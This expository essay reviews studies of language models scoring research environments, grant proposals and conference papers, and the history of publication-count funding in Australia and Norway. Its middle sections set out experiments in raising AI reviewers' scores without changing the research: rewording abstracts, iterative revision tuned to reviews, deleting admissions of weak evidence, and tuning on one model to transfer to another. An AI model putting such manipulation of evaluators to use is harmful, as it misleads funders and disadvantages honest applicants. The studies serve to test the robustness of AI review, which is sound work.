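Automated scores correlate most strongly with expert scores for the statements in which departments describe their research strategy, staff, income and facilities. In *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?*, Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd (2025) gave ChatGPT 4o-mini 1,872 such statements from the 2021 REF, told it to act as a very strict expert, and averaged five scores for each. The rank correlation with the panels' scores was above 0.7 in 14 of the 34 subject areas and between 0.6 and 0.7 in another 13. It was highest in sociology, at 0.79.

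Automated scores match expert scores more closely for environment statements than for articles partly because the REF publishes environment scores for each submission, so Kousha and colleagues could compare each statement with its own score instead of a departmental average. Environment statements may also be easier to score without much understanding. Kousha and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which the topics that statements mentioned accounted for about 59% of the variation in panel scores, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.77. Another found that in 2014, universities in the Russell Group of large research universities tended to score higher than others with similar income and size. If a university's reputation influenced panels, it might also influence a model trained on similar opinions, which would increase the agreement between their scores.

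Clinical medicine was an exception, with a correlation of 0.30 that was not statistically significant. ChatGPT gave top marks to 23 of the 31 departments, while the panel gave them to only four. Nearly all clinical departments are rich compared with departments in other subjects. Panel members compare them with one another, but the model scored each statement separately.

### Grant applications

Tests on grant proposals are rarer because funders keep unsuccessful ones confidential. UKRI let Thelwall and colleagues work in a secure computing environment without internet access, which ruled out ChatGPT and similar services. They tested six downloadable models on applications to four open calls from 2023, two run by the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) and two by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). Human reviewers had the whole application, but the models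 were given only the vision and approach sections, even though their instructions also listed criteria such as the team's ability and the budget.

Gemma 3 27B's scores matched the expert scores most closely. Thelwall and colleagues had it score each application ten times with slightly different prompts, then averaged the results. The table gives mean rank correlations across the four funding calls.

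| Experts compared | Model with the experts' average | Model with one expert | One expert with another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Panel members | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The model's scores correlated with a single reviewer's at 0.19, compared with 0.24 between two reviewers, and the missing sections may explain some of that gap. The model's 0.26 is its correlation with the average of several reviewers. That average is less noisy than one reviewer's score, so almost anything will correlate better with it. By the formula used above, a human reviewer would correlate at about 0.34 with the average of three others, so the 0.26 doesn't show that the model did better than a reviewer.

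The gap is much wider for panel members, but that comparison is less fair to the model. Panel members had read the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which probably brought their scores closer together, and the model was given neither. They also scored only shortlisted applications, and it is harder to rank proposals that are all fairly good.

Thelwall and colleagues calculate that someone choosing between two proposals by always picking the one with the higher Gemma score would agree with the reviewers' average 57 to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They think this could be good enough to help with triage, as at the "la Caixa" Foundation, provided people check the rejections.

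That check is needed because a funder that rejected the bottom fifth of applications on the model's score alone would lose about 11% of the applications in the reviewers' top fifth, assuming bell-shaped scores and a correlation of 0.26. Using one extra human reviewer's score instead would lose about 8%. The model isn't dramatically worse than a person at this, but few funders would let one person reject a fifth of the applications unchecked.

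### The right average in the wrong order

Language models tend to give higher scores than experts do. On the reviewers' six-point scale, Gemma's average score was higher than theirs in all four UKRI calls, and its scores varied less than half as much. A funder can easily correct this by rescaling the scores or telling the model to be stricter, but the ranking may remain as poor as before.

*Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (Qin, Jie and colleagues, 2026) shows that bringing a model's scores closer to human scores on average does not necessarily bring its ranking of papers closer to the human ranking. The study used 7,083 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. With ordinary instructions, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored papers well above the human average. Adding guidance about how selective the conference is, including advice to choose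 the lower score when in doubt, cut the average gap from 1.46 points to 0.20, but the rank correlation with human scores hardly changed, from 0.38 to 0.39. When Qin and colleagues also showed the model past scoring patterns and told it to mark down its first impression, the average gap fell to 0.05 points, but the rank correlation fell to 0.32.

A close match between average scores doesn't show that a system ranks papers in the right order, which is what matters to someone hoping for promotion. A university could truthfully report that its system's average score was within 0.05 points of the experts' average even if the system put many papers in the wrong order.

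### Why an abstract can be enough

Models often do no better with the full text than with an abstract or summary. In the Sheffield test, the full text raised ChatGPT's scores without clearly improving their correlation with the school's ratings. On the Swedish proposals, Gemma's scores correlated with the reviewers' at 0.33 when it was given only titles and summaries and at 0.24 when it was given the full proposals, though with 142 proposals the difference could be due to chance.

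Langfeldt and colleagues offer several explanations. Models can lose track of the relevant facts in a long document. They may also pick up misleading cues, such as a literature review's criticism of other people's work. The abstract of a published article contains much of the useful information because it sums up claims that journal reviewers have already checked.

They conclude that the scores are guesses rather than evaluations, which fits some of the reports the models wrote. When ChatGPT had only the abstract, it sometimes wrote that a paper gave too little detail about its sample or data coding, when the full paper described both. The score may still have been about right, but the reason given for it was false, and an author who received such a report could fairly ask for the decision to be reconsidered.

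The argument would be stronger if anyone had given human experts the same abstracts. An experienced professor can probably also guess a paper's grade fairly well from its abstract, and that wouldn't mean the professor can't evaluate papers. The result does show that a moderate correlation is possible without checking whether the analysis is sound. Rigour is one of the three criteria REF panels judge, and an abstract contains little evidence of it.

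Models given complete papers may do better on this point. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) asked GPT-4o to score finance papers from 2024 conferences, then checked which were published in the three leading finance journals within two years. Papers with an overall score one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to be published. Scores for correctness and clear writing predicted publication, but scores for originality and significance did not. Giving the model a well-known refereeing guide that emphasizes importance did not help.

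Lu and colleagues recommend leaving technical checks to the model and judgements of importance to people. This is a sensible precaution, but their evidence for such a sharp division is weak. Only 18 of the 276 papers in the main analysis appeared in those journals, so the study could easily have missed a modest ability in the model to judge significance. Publication also depends on factors other than quality.

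### Results with newer models

Most of these tests used small or old models because funders want confidential proposals to stay on secure machines and large datasets are expensive to run through paid services. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) gives the volume of text as its reason for choosing downloadable models. Gemma 3 dates from March 2025, so its correlation of 0.26 is weak evidence of how well the best current model could score the same applications.

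Newer models do not always match expert scores more closely than older ones. For environment statements in communication, media and library studies, Kousha and colleagues found that ChatGPT 5's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the panel's, against 0.67 for ChatGPT 4o-mini. In clinical medicine, ChatGPT 5.1 reached only 0.31, no better than the older model. On the finance papers, GPT-5 showed much the same pattern as GPT-4o. In the UKRI test, the two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did not outperform the simpler Gemma.

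*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.60 between GPT-5's scores for individual papers and the average human scores, far above the figures for REF articles. The two results aren't directly comparable, because each paper in this study had its own human scores. GPT-5's scores were still higher than the human ones, averaging 6.8 compared with 4.3. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes an automated reviewer that agreed with human decisions on ICLR papers about as well as human reviewers had agreed with each other in an experiment at another conference.

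*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the most recent models in these studies, but it counted their comments rather than comparing scores, assuming that weaker papers should attract more criticism. It paired strong and weak machine-learning papers, and a reviewing system built on GPT-5.5 made more comments on the weak paper in 83% of pairs. The figure for Claude Opus 4.7 was 74%. These papers were much easier to tell apart than the applications a funder compares, because the pairs set the most cited or highest-rated papers against rejected or low-rated ones. The papers also dated from 2021 and 2022, so the models may have learned in training which ones became famous. When the strong papers were those a conference had chosen for special presentation, GPT-5.5's figure fell to 66%, and the sample was so small that chance could explain the result.

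The same system caught 72% of the errors that Nguyen and colleagues had planted in other papers, which is a more direct sign that it can examine the research itself. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists compared reviews of papers from Nature group journals and judged GPT-5.2's at least as good as the top-rated human reviewer's for nearly half the papers. They also found that the AI reviewers' points were more often important than the human reviewers', but less often correct.

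A current model, then, would probably beat Gemma at scoring grant applications, especially if it could read the whole application. How much better it would do is unknown, though disagreement among reviewers limits how high the correlation with their scores could go. UKRI could measure the improvement in its planned trial on past applications.

### Averaging over many papers

Automated scores that are inaccurate for individual papers can still produce an accurate average for a department. Suppose an automated score typically differs from a fair panel's score by 0.8 stars, and is as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors on different papers are independent, the typical error of the average is 0.8 divided by the square root of the number of papers, which is 0.4 stars for four papers and 0.1 for 64.

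If the model also marks down a particular kind of research by 0.3 stars, that part of the error doesn't shrink. The table's last column combines both parts of the error for a researcher or department that does only that kind of research.

| Papers averaged | Random error only | Random error and a shared bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 64 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

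Suppose the bar is an average of three stars, and a lecturer with four papers and a department with 64 both deserve an average of 3.2. If the scoring errors are purely random and normally distributed, the lecturer's average score will fall below the bar 31% of the time and the department's 2% of the time. This difference is the argument for using automated scores to divide block grants but not to decide promotions.

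With the bias, both have an expected score of 2.9. The lecturer now fails 60% of the time and the department 84% of the time, because averaging makes the department's score more consistent but doesn't remove the bias. The bias harms departments that do more of the disfavoured research than their rivals. It would do no harm if it lowered every competitor's score by the same amount.

Averaging 30 scores from one model for the same paper reduces the variation between runs but not the model's consistent errors. Using several models should help more, but only if their errors differ. On the Swedish proposals, Sandström and Thelwall found an average correlation of 0.34 between pairs of models, but only 0.22 between the models and the reviewers. The models' scores may reflect something real that the reviewers missed, but more probably the models share some biases, in which case their agreement would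 give false confidence.

Universities mostly use these scores to decide which individual papers to submit. Averaging helps least with these decisions, and a lecturer may have only two or three papers to offer.

### Biases by field, method, country and journal

In the REF tests, the correlations with expert scores tended to be strongest in the health and physical sciences and weakest in the arts and humanities. Gemma didn't give any article in history, philosophy or English more than three stars, although the REF panels found world-leading work in all three. A university that ranked historians and chemists on one scale would therefore put the historians at a disadvantage. Comparing historians only with other historians would remove that disadvantage, but it wouldn't restore the distinctions at the top that the model never made.

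Qin and colleagues also found gaps between topic areas within machine learning, even after rescaling the models' scores to match the human average and spread. Relative to human reviewers, all four of their models tended to score papers with many formulas lower than otherwise similar papers with few. Papers with longer titles did better. These are associations, and the human reviewers may be the ones who overrate formulas. Either way, theorists and experimenters could fare differently under a machine than under a panel. Langfeldt and colleagues cite other research that suggests biases for or against certain methods, and against older articles and those with short abstracts.

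Thelwall and Kurt (2025) found that ChatGPT's average scores differed by the first author's country, but this doesn't prove bias, because average quality may also differ by country. The risk is clearer for language. Qin and colleagues cite a study in which two models scoring humanities and social science papers had opposite language preferences. A funder that replaced one model with the other could therefore reverse who is at a disadvantage, even if its policy stayed the same.

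Lu and colleagues cite research showing that language models' ratings of economics papers follow the prestige of the journals that published them, and that some models rate a paper higher when it carries a prominent author's name. Human reviewers can be swayed by prestige at least as much. Lu and colleagues also cite a field experiment in which 65% of reviewers recommended rejecting a finance paper when they saw only an unknown author's name, compared with 23% when they saw only a Nobel laureate's.

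One advantage of automated scoring is that a university can delete the names from a paper before a machine scores it, so that they can't affect the score. Langfeldt and colleagues removed author and journal details from their PDFs for this reason. Environment statements are much harder to anonymise, because a university can hardly describe its laboratories, partners and history without identifying itself. Deleting names also doesn't stop a machine from giving higher scores to abstracts written in a certain style, which any author can learn to imitate.

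## Experiments on raising a machine's score by rewording

Imitating a style helps an author only if the style itself raises the score. Published papers can show whether machine scores follow writing style more closely than expert scores do, but not whether the style causes the higher scores, because people who do better research may also write differently. In *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) averaged the scores that three ChatGPT models had given each of 99,277 REF article abstracts. Their main measure of complexity was the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which uses sentence and word length to estimate the school grade a reader would need. ChatGPT's scores rose with grade level in 23 of the 34 subject areas and fell in one. Departments' average REF scores, which are based on expert review, rose with it in nine and fell in six.

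Part of that gap could come from using departmental averages, which weaken correlations. In engineering, grade level had a correlation of 0.215 with ChatGPT's scores and 0.073 with REF scores, a difference that averaging alone could produce.

For a smaller sample of 500 articles in each of six health and life science areas, Kousha and Thelwall compared ChatGPT's scores with Thelwall's own estimates for individual articles. In clinical medicine, grade level correlated at 0.329 with ChatGPT's scores and at 0.124 with Thelwall's. (One table in the paper gives 0.220 and 0.039 instead, but the text and the other results fit the higher pair, so two captions are probably swapped.) Thelwall is an information scientist, not a clinician, so the gap shows that ChatGPT's scores followed complex language more closely than one careful outsider's did.

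The evidence from the humanities is better. In modern languages, longer sentences went with lower departmental REF scores (a correlation of −0.198), but ChatGPT's scores had little or no relationship with sentence length. Averaging by department shouldn't have created the REF correlation, though it can hide correlations.

Longer abstracts had higher ChatGPT scores in 22 areas, including history, but lower scores in seven, including clinical medicine. Even if length affected the scores, padding an abstract would not help a paper in clinical medicine.

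In *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026), Kousha and Thelwall searched abstracts for 282 phrases that claim novelty, such as "an innovative approach". About 17% of abstracts contained at least one, and these scored 0.08 to 0.11 stars higher on average, depending on the panel. In health and life sciences, the difference was 0.116 for originality, 0.023 for significance and almost nothing for rigour. The higher scores could come from the phrases themselves or from the claims being true. ChatGPT was given only titles and abstracts, so it could do little to check the claims.

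### The same research in different words

In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the writing of papers but not the research. They had language models reword the abstracts of 80 rejected conference papers, leaving the other 96% of the text alone. Half the papers came from ICLR and half from Agents4Science, a conference that accepts AI-generated research. The models used three kinds of rewording: keeping the abstract's meaning, writing a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating the claims. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 Mini then reviewed each version eight times.

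For about 38% of the papers, at least one rewording produced a statistically significant rise in the average rating. Successful rewordings gained an average of 1.31 points out of ten with Gemini and 0.88 with GPT. These figures somewhat overstate the method's effect. Each paper had three chances to pass a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, so up to 15% could have passed even if wording made no difference, although 38% is well above that. The average gains also leave out every paper for which rewording failed.

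New abstracts that stayed faithful to the paper raised scores more than the exaggerated ones did, so a rule against false claims would not stop this kind of gaming. Clearer writing does not seem to explain the gains. The ratings for soundness and contribution rose more than the rating for presentation, even though the methods and results were unchanged.

Random variation matters even more in *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026), which used 984 papers submitted to the shared reviewing system of the main computational linguistics conferences. One model, Qwen3.6-35B, reviewed each paper and edited it in response, repeating the process ten times. When the instructions allowed only superficial edits, 36% of papers ended with a higher score and 22% with a lower one. But when the model rescored the unedited papers, 27% received a higher score and 28% a lower one. The edits therefore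 added only about nine percentage points to the share of papers whose scores rose. The difference was larger among papers that the conferences had rejected, with scores rising for 42% after edits and 26% without them.

Allowing the model to invent results was no more effective. Scores rose for about 36% of papers and fell for 28%. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards mostly kept it from fabricating evidence, or that the changes made the papers inconsistent.

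### Why the effects differ so much

*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains. Its system revised over 500 preprints for up to eight rounds and, unlike the one in *Review Arcade*, kept a revision only if it improved the reviews. The system could change the framing and explanation but not the data, equations or results. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of ten, and 75% of papers gained at least one point. Repeated reviews of the same paper typically differed by less than 0.3 points, so chance can't explain much of the increase.

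A single rewrite raised scores by only 0.25 to 0.33 points on a subset of the same papers. An ordinary revising system that used the same number of rounds, but was not designed to game the reviewer, achieved more than half the full gain. This complicates any ban on the practice, because a researcher who repeatedly revises a paper using AI feedback could get much of the benefit without meaning to game anything.

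Yang and colleagues describe a paper whose method was tested on only two datasets, which the first review criticised. After the revision called the datasets "complementary data regimes", the new review repeated the phrase as a strength, and the score rose from 3 to 6. Some of the permitted edits went beyond presentation, however. The system could remove authors' admissions that their experiments were insufficient, and a human reviewer might also score a paper higher without them. Where a paper's evidence was plainly thin, the gains from rewording levelled off at a score of about 5 to 5.5.

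*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer AI reviewers and found much smaller average effects. The researchers produced 4,200 versions of 120 ICLR submissions and had five models score them. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the papers to be more persuasive in every respect studied, scores rose by only 0.02 to 0.05 points on average, compared with 0.29 to 0.46 for rewrites by Claude Opus 4.8. Some reviewers' scores barely changed, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored GPT-5.5's rewrites lower than the originals.

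This experiment and Yang and colleagues' both used GPT-5 mini as a reviewer, so their results can be roughly compared. Small differences in the table mean little because the papers and instructions differed.

| How the papers changed | Average change in GPT-5 mini's score, out of ten |
|---|---|
| One rewrite by GPT-5.5, ordinary review | +0.12 |
| One rewrite by GPT-5.5, strict review | +0.28 |
| One rewrite by Claude Opus 4.8, ordinary review | +0.47 |
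| One rewrite by Claude Opus 4.8, strict review | +0.83 |
| Up to eight rounds, keeping what improved the reviews | +0.91 |

How easily an author can raise a score therefore depends on the model, on who does the rewriting and on how hard they try. A funder that tried one round of rewording and saw little change would learn little about how far a determined applicant could raise the score.

The strict instructions told reviewers to demand concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation for its own sake. These instructions lowered the average score by 1.36 points but did not consistently reduce the effect of rewriting.

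Li, Wang and colleagues also toned down papers' claims of novelty, which lowered scores by 0.35 points on average, more than the 0.19 points that bolder claims added. An honest researcher who hedges could therefore be at a disadvantage even if nobody else games the score.

They also found that rewriting raised low scores and lowered high ones. Chance alone would produce part of this, since an unusually low score is often partly bad luck. Chance may also explain part of another result from Li, Zhang and colleagues, who succeeded with over half the papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected but fewer than 30% of borderline ones. Averaging eight reviews reduces the effect of chance but doesn't remove it.

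### Practising on a different model

Keeping the model secret protects a funder only if wording tuned to one model fails on others. Li, Zhang and colleagues tuned abstracts to one model and one set of instructions, then tested them with other models and instructions, including models from a different company. The rewording generally worked less often, but where it did work, the gain was about as large as before. Yang and colleagues report that revisions tuned to one model remained effective on another.

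Suppose, using invented numbers, that practising rewording on the funder's own model would raise the scores of 40 proposals in 100, and practising on a public model would raise the scores of 20. Keeping the funder's model secret would then halve the number of proposals that gain, but 20 would still move ahead of honest competitors. Secrecy would also not stop an author from improving the odds by practising on several models at once.

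Hiding the model still has some use. Claude Sonnet 5 gave lower scores to GPT-5.5's rewrites, so an applicant who guesses the wrong model can end up worse off. Li, Wang and colleagues found that reviewers agreed more about which papers were good than about which ones benefited from rewriting. An applicant might therefore expect some gain on average but couldn't count on it for a particular proposal.

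Spending more on rewording may raise a score further. Li, Zhang and colleagues tuned an abstract in about five minutes for about $1. For one paper on which this had worked poorly, spending about 17 times as much added roughly another point. This is only one paper, but a university with a research office could easily pay that much for every application.

### From conference papers to grants and the REF

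Nearly all these experiments used computer science papers, mostly about machine learning. When Li, Zhang and colleagues reworded the abstracts of 20 published *Nature Communications* articles, scores rose significantly for four articles with Gemini and one with GPT. They point out that these articles were about twice as long as the conference papers, so the abstract was a smaller part of what the model read. The articles had also already passed review at a selective journal, whereas the conference papers had all been rejected.

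A university submitting to the REF can't reword the abstract of an article that a journal has already published. Authors could write future abstracts with a machine in mind, and those abstracts might affect scores more than they did in the experiments if the scoring system reads only titles and abstracts. Statements about a department's research environment are easier to tailor, because universities write them for the assessment and can revise them until the deadline.

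Gaming would be harder to separate from improvement in grant proposals than it was in conference papers. The experiments could keep the results fixed because the research was finished. A proposal has a plan and perhaps some preliminary data, and rewriting the plan may change what the researcher is promising to do. Rewriting may also improve the plan, since an applicant who has to explain a method clearly sometimes notices that it won't work. Proposal scores could also be easier to move because there is less finished evidence to constrain them.

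One small study does use real proposals. As Kousha and Thelwall describe it, Machado (2026) had ChatGPT-4o choose between pairs from 139 applications to the Austrian Science Fund. The human panel was more likely to fund applications that human reviewers had rated as more novel, but ChatGPT was no more likely to choose them. A model could therefore give higher scores to proposals that claim novelty without favouring those that experts consider novel. Machado didn't reword any applications, so the study can't show how easily an applicant could have changed the result.

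The models are also changing quickly. Yang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, and a funder choosing a system now would probably choose something newer. Most of the rewrites by Li, Wang and colleagues raised the scores given by GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 little or not at all, which is mildly encouraging. But that experiment gave the rewriting model at most one review to work from, and the large gains in other experiments came from repeated attempts. It is still unknown whether repeated attempts would raise the scores that newer models give.

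### Human reviewers and AI-assisted applications

Human reviewers also respond to presentation, and to some extent they should, since it is hard to responsibly fund a proposal that nobody can follow. The best recent evidence on whether machine-assisted writing helps applicants with human reviewers comes from *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers obtained about 4,100 confidential applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1,600 to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the two main US funders of academic science, from two large universities. They used the words in each abstract to estimate how much of it a language model had altered, then compared applications by the same investigator.

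At NIH, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI involvement was associated with an increase of about four percentage points in the chance of funding. At NSF, there was no significant relationship. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* reports that the difference between the agencies also held within biomedical research, so topic alone probably doesn't explain it. But the NSF sample was less than half the size of the NIH one and may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

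The four points may come from the type of project rather than the writing. Qian and colleagues warn that investigators may use AI more for safe, incremental projects, which NIH may be more willing to fund. Applications with more AI involvement did resemble work that NIH had recently funded more closely. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) presents this link as cause and effect, but the study found only a correlation.

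AI involvement was also associated with more complex writing, which tended to get higher scores from ChatGPT in the REF data. If funders used a similar model for triage, AI-assisted applications might gain a second advantage before any human had read them. NIH has said since July 2025 that it won't treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original work, while NSF encourages but doesn't require applicants to disclose their use of AI.

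An advantage available to every applicant tends to disappear, but the extra applications remain. The Research on Research Institute found that applications to 12 funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026). The analysis links the rise to generative AI, though tighter university budgets could also push people to apply more often. If a scheme made 100 awards from 400 applications, and applications then grew by 57% with no increase in budget, its success rate would fall from 25% to about 16%. That drop of about 9 percentage points is more than twice the advantage at NIH.

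### What a fair comparison would need

The four points at NIH are a difference in the chance of funding among applications that differed in many ways, while the 1.21 points in Yang and colleagues' experiment are a change in score after deliberate tuning. Comparing the two figures therefore can't establish that machines are easier to impress. A fair comparison would give human reviewers and machines the same applications in original and reworded versions, with each human randomly assigned one version of each application. Independent experts would first have to confirm that both versions described the same research plan.

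For a fair comparison, the trial would also need versions tuned to human reviewers' comments, because text tuned to a machine's reviews will affect machines more. Each machine would have to score the unedited applications repeatedly, because *Review Arcade* shows how many scores rise without edits.

The trial should report how many applications crossed the funding line, because raw point gains would be misleading. If one machine's scores for different applications typically vary by 0.5 points and a human panel's by 1.5, a gain of 0.5 points moves an application much further up the machine's ranking than the panel's.

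Such a trial would be expensive, mainly because human reviewers disagree so much. As a rule of thumb, detecting a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation takes about 400 independent reviews of each version. A funder could avoid affecting anyone's grant by running the trial on past applications, but the reviewers would have to be people who hadn't seen the applications before and didn't know which had won.

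## How universities responded to funding formulas

A ministry normally introduces a funding formula for every university at once, so researchers have to estimate its effect by comparing years, countries or types of institution. In a comparison of 31 countries, Checchi and colleagues (2019) report that earlier studies mostly found that the number of papers rose after performance-based funding arrived, but could not easily separate its effect from other changes. The findings on quality were mixed. *The effect of research evaluation exercises on research output*, a study of Italy by Bratti, Cicero and colleagues, describes robust evidence as very sparse.

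### The Australian dispute

At the start of the 1990s, the Australian government began dividing some of its research funding among universities by formula. At first the formula counted only universities' external research income. Universities started reporting their publications in 1993, and the government added publication counts to the formula in 1995.

Linda Butler of the Australian National University found in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003) that the country's share of papers in the Science Citation Index, a large database of journals, rose by 25% in about a decade. Over much the same period, Australia's citation ranking among 11 OECD countries fell from sixth in 1988 to tenth by 1993. Butler blamed a growing culture of evaluation, in which universities earned money for the number of papers they published and distributed it internally on the same basis.

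In *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?*, Butler (2004) divided journals into four groups by how often their papers were cited. The table shows how Australian universities' share of the world's papers changed in each group.

| Journals | 1981–85 to 1988–92 | 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most cited quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
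| Least cited quarter | −4% | +100% |

The formula paid the same modest amount for an article in *Nature* as for one in an obscure journal. An article earned a university A$761 in 1996 and A$1,089 in 2000, but only reached A$3,307 in 2002, after the growth shown in the table. Butler (2003) says in *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* that many universities passed the money on to the departments or individuals who had earned it, so the incentive could reach the people writing the papers. Technopolis suspects that researchers care more about esteem and career prospects than about their institution's income.

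Butler's strongest evidence is a comparison with Australian hospitals, government research agencies and CSIRO, the national science organisation. They also did research but got no money from the formula, and none of them shows a turning point in the early 1990s. Butler also checked whether growth in the university sector explained the extra papers. Institutions that had recently joined the sector produced less than a third of them, and staff numbers rose no faster than before.

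Part of the growth may still have come from academics switching journals. Auditors accepted any journal in the index as peer reviewed, whereas universities had to prove that other journals were. An academic who switched from an unindexed journal to an indexed one would add a paper to Butler's data without writing more.

Fourteen years after Butler's first article, van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with longer time series and came to the opposite conclusion. They found that Australia's share of papers and the quality of those papers had both improved, and that any effect of the funding on quality was positive. They also found little sign of the decline when they reconstructed Butler's data.

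Whether the policy seems to have caused Australia's decline depends on which start date is used. Butler's figures show that Australia had already fallen to tenth place two years before publications entered the formula. *Australian Science* (1996), a government report by the Bureau of Industry Economics, also dates the sharp part of the fall from the late 1980s, and the growth in Australia's share of papers from about 1988. If the policy is dated from 1995, the decline came first and the formula can be credited with the later recovery. The decline looks like a result of the policy if the start date is the late 1980s, when some universities were already changing how they managed research. Butler's first article blames evaluation in general, which fits the earlier date. The 2004 chapter makes the stronger claim that the extra output is "a direct result" of the funding formulas, which the dates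 support less well.

The end date also matters because a longer series includes 2001, when the government nearly tripled the money it distributed by formula, and the mid-2000s, when it was planning a national assessment of research quality. Any improvement in citation figures in those years could be due to either of these or to something else.

The Bureau of Industry Economics found that Denmark, Norway and Sweden had falls similar in size to Australia's, although none of them had introduced a national publication incentive by then. This comparison makes the formula a weaker explanation for Australia's fall. However, Australia's fall was unusually broad, covering 15 of 20 scientific fields, while the average country had nine fields in decline. The bureau also noted that Australia had recovered from an earlier drop in the 1970s.

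A country's relative citation score can rise without any change in its research if the world average falls. Suppose papers worldwide average five citations and so do Australia's, giving Australia a relative score of 1. If newcomers then add 25% more papers, averaging 2.5 citations each, the world average falls to 4.5 and Australia's score rises to 1.11. *The dynamically changing publication universe as a reference point* (2018) examines this problem using the growth of Chinese publishing.

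Average and total impact can also move in opposite directions. In another invented example, a country has 100 papers in leading journals, cited ten times each, and 100 in minor journals, cited twice each. If the number in leading journals grows by 28% and the number in minor journals doubles, total citations rise by 40% while the average per paper falls from 6 to about 5.1. This possibility can't settle the dispute by itself, because van den Besselaar and colleagues found that the average had improved too, according to *When research assessment exercises leave room for opportunistic behavior* (2018).

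Several specialists replied, including Butler, who argued that the critics had misunderstood the Australian context, and Diana Hicks, who wrote about the difficulty of deciding in which year a policy should show its effect. In *When social scientists disagree*, Martin (2017) compared the two conclusions and asked what could explain the conflict.

The evidence that universities published more in response to the formula, especially in less cited journals, is fairly good, because other Australian research bodies didn't show the same pattern. The evidence that the formula lowered or raised quality is much weaker, and international comparisons haven't settled the matter. Sandström and van den Besselaar report in a ScienceNordic article that differences in total funding account for nearly 70% of the variation between countries in highly cited output, which leaves about 30% for all other factors,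 including how governments allocate core funding.

A ministerial paper in 1999 said that the publication count had probably increased volume at the expense of quality, and proposed dropping it. The universities' association objected. Over half the universities, particularly smaller ones, earned more than the notional 10% of their main research grant through publications, and one earned over 40%. The government kept the count. Central Queensland University later complained that collecting and checking its publications cost more than the publications brought in.

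A preference for volume seems to have lasted inside Australian universities. Peter Woelert describes their internal performance measures as more strongly based on quantity than those in the UK or US. *Australian research output in Economics & Business* (2017), updated in 2018, reports that the University of Melbourne rose from 59th to 31st in the world by number of papers in those subjects between 2004 and 2018, but fell from 149th to 248th by citations per paper. The update warns that an apparent boom in output may only reflect a bigger database. A longer list of ranked universities could also lower a university's rank without any change in its papers.

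### Norway's weighted points

According to Schneider in *Publications or Citations*, the designers of Norway's model knew about the Australian experience and tried to avoid repeating it by paying more for publications in leading journals. Sivertsen (2018), who advised on the design, gives the weights in *The Norwegian Model in Norway*.

| Type of publication | Ordinary outlet | Top-level outlet |
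|---|---|---|
| Journal article | 1 | 3 |
| Chapter in an edited book | 0.7 | 1 |
| Book | 5 | 8 |

National committees of researchers propose the top-level outlets, which together may publish at most about 20% of the work in a field. For work published since 2015, an institution's points are the publication's weight multiplied by the square root of the institution's share of the authors. If one of a paper's four authors works at the institution, its share is 0.25 and the square root is 0.5. It therefore gets 1.5 points for an article in a top-level journal, which has a weight of 3, and 0.5 points for one in an ordinary journal, which has a weight of 1. Cristin's *Calculation of points for academic publications* adds a multiplier of 1.3 for foreign co-authors, which would raise the figures to 1.95 and 0.65.

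Before 2015 the institution used the share itself, so the same top-level article would have earned 0.75 points before any multiplier. That rule put subjects with long author lists at a disadvantage. Professors in the humanities averaged about two and a half times as many points as professors in medicine.

The weights reduce the reward for splitting a study into several papers but don't remove it. When all the authors work at the same institution, one article in a top-level journal earns three points, while four thin articles in ordinary journals earn four.

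Norway's government first used publication points to distribute money in 2006, and they moved only about 2% of the sector's funding. In *Evaluation of the Norwegian Publication Indicator*, Aagaard, Bloch and colleagues (2014) found that total points rose by 82% between 2004 and 2012. Points depend on what institutions report, but Norwegian papers in Web of Science, an international database, also rose by 69%, so better reporting can't explain the whole increase. However, the growth in Web of Science papers had started before the formula, and research budgets were rising sharply, which Aagaard and colleagues thought accounted for part of the increase.

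The number of researchers with at least one publication a year almost tripled, while research staff grew by only about 21%. This is hard to reconcile with the 82% rise in points, because average points per publishing researcher fell by just 9%, which implies a much larger rise in the total. Wider coverage or more complete registration may explain some of the increase in publishing researchers. Still, large universities lost some of their share of points to smaller institutions, which is consistent with the evaluation's interpretation that the formula had most effect where people had published little before.

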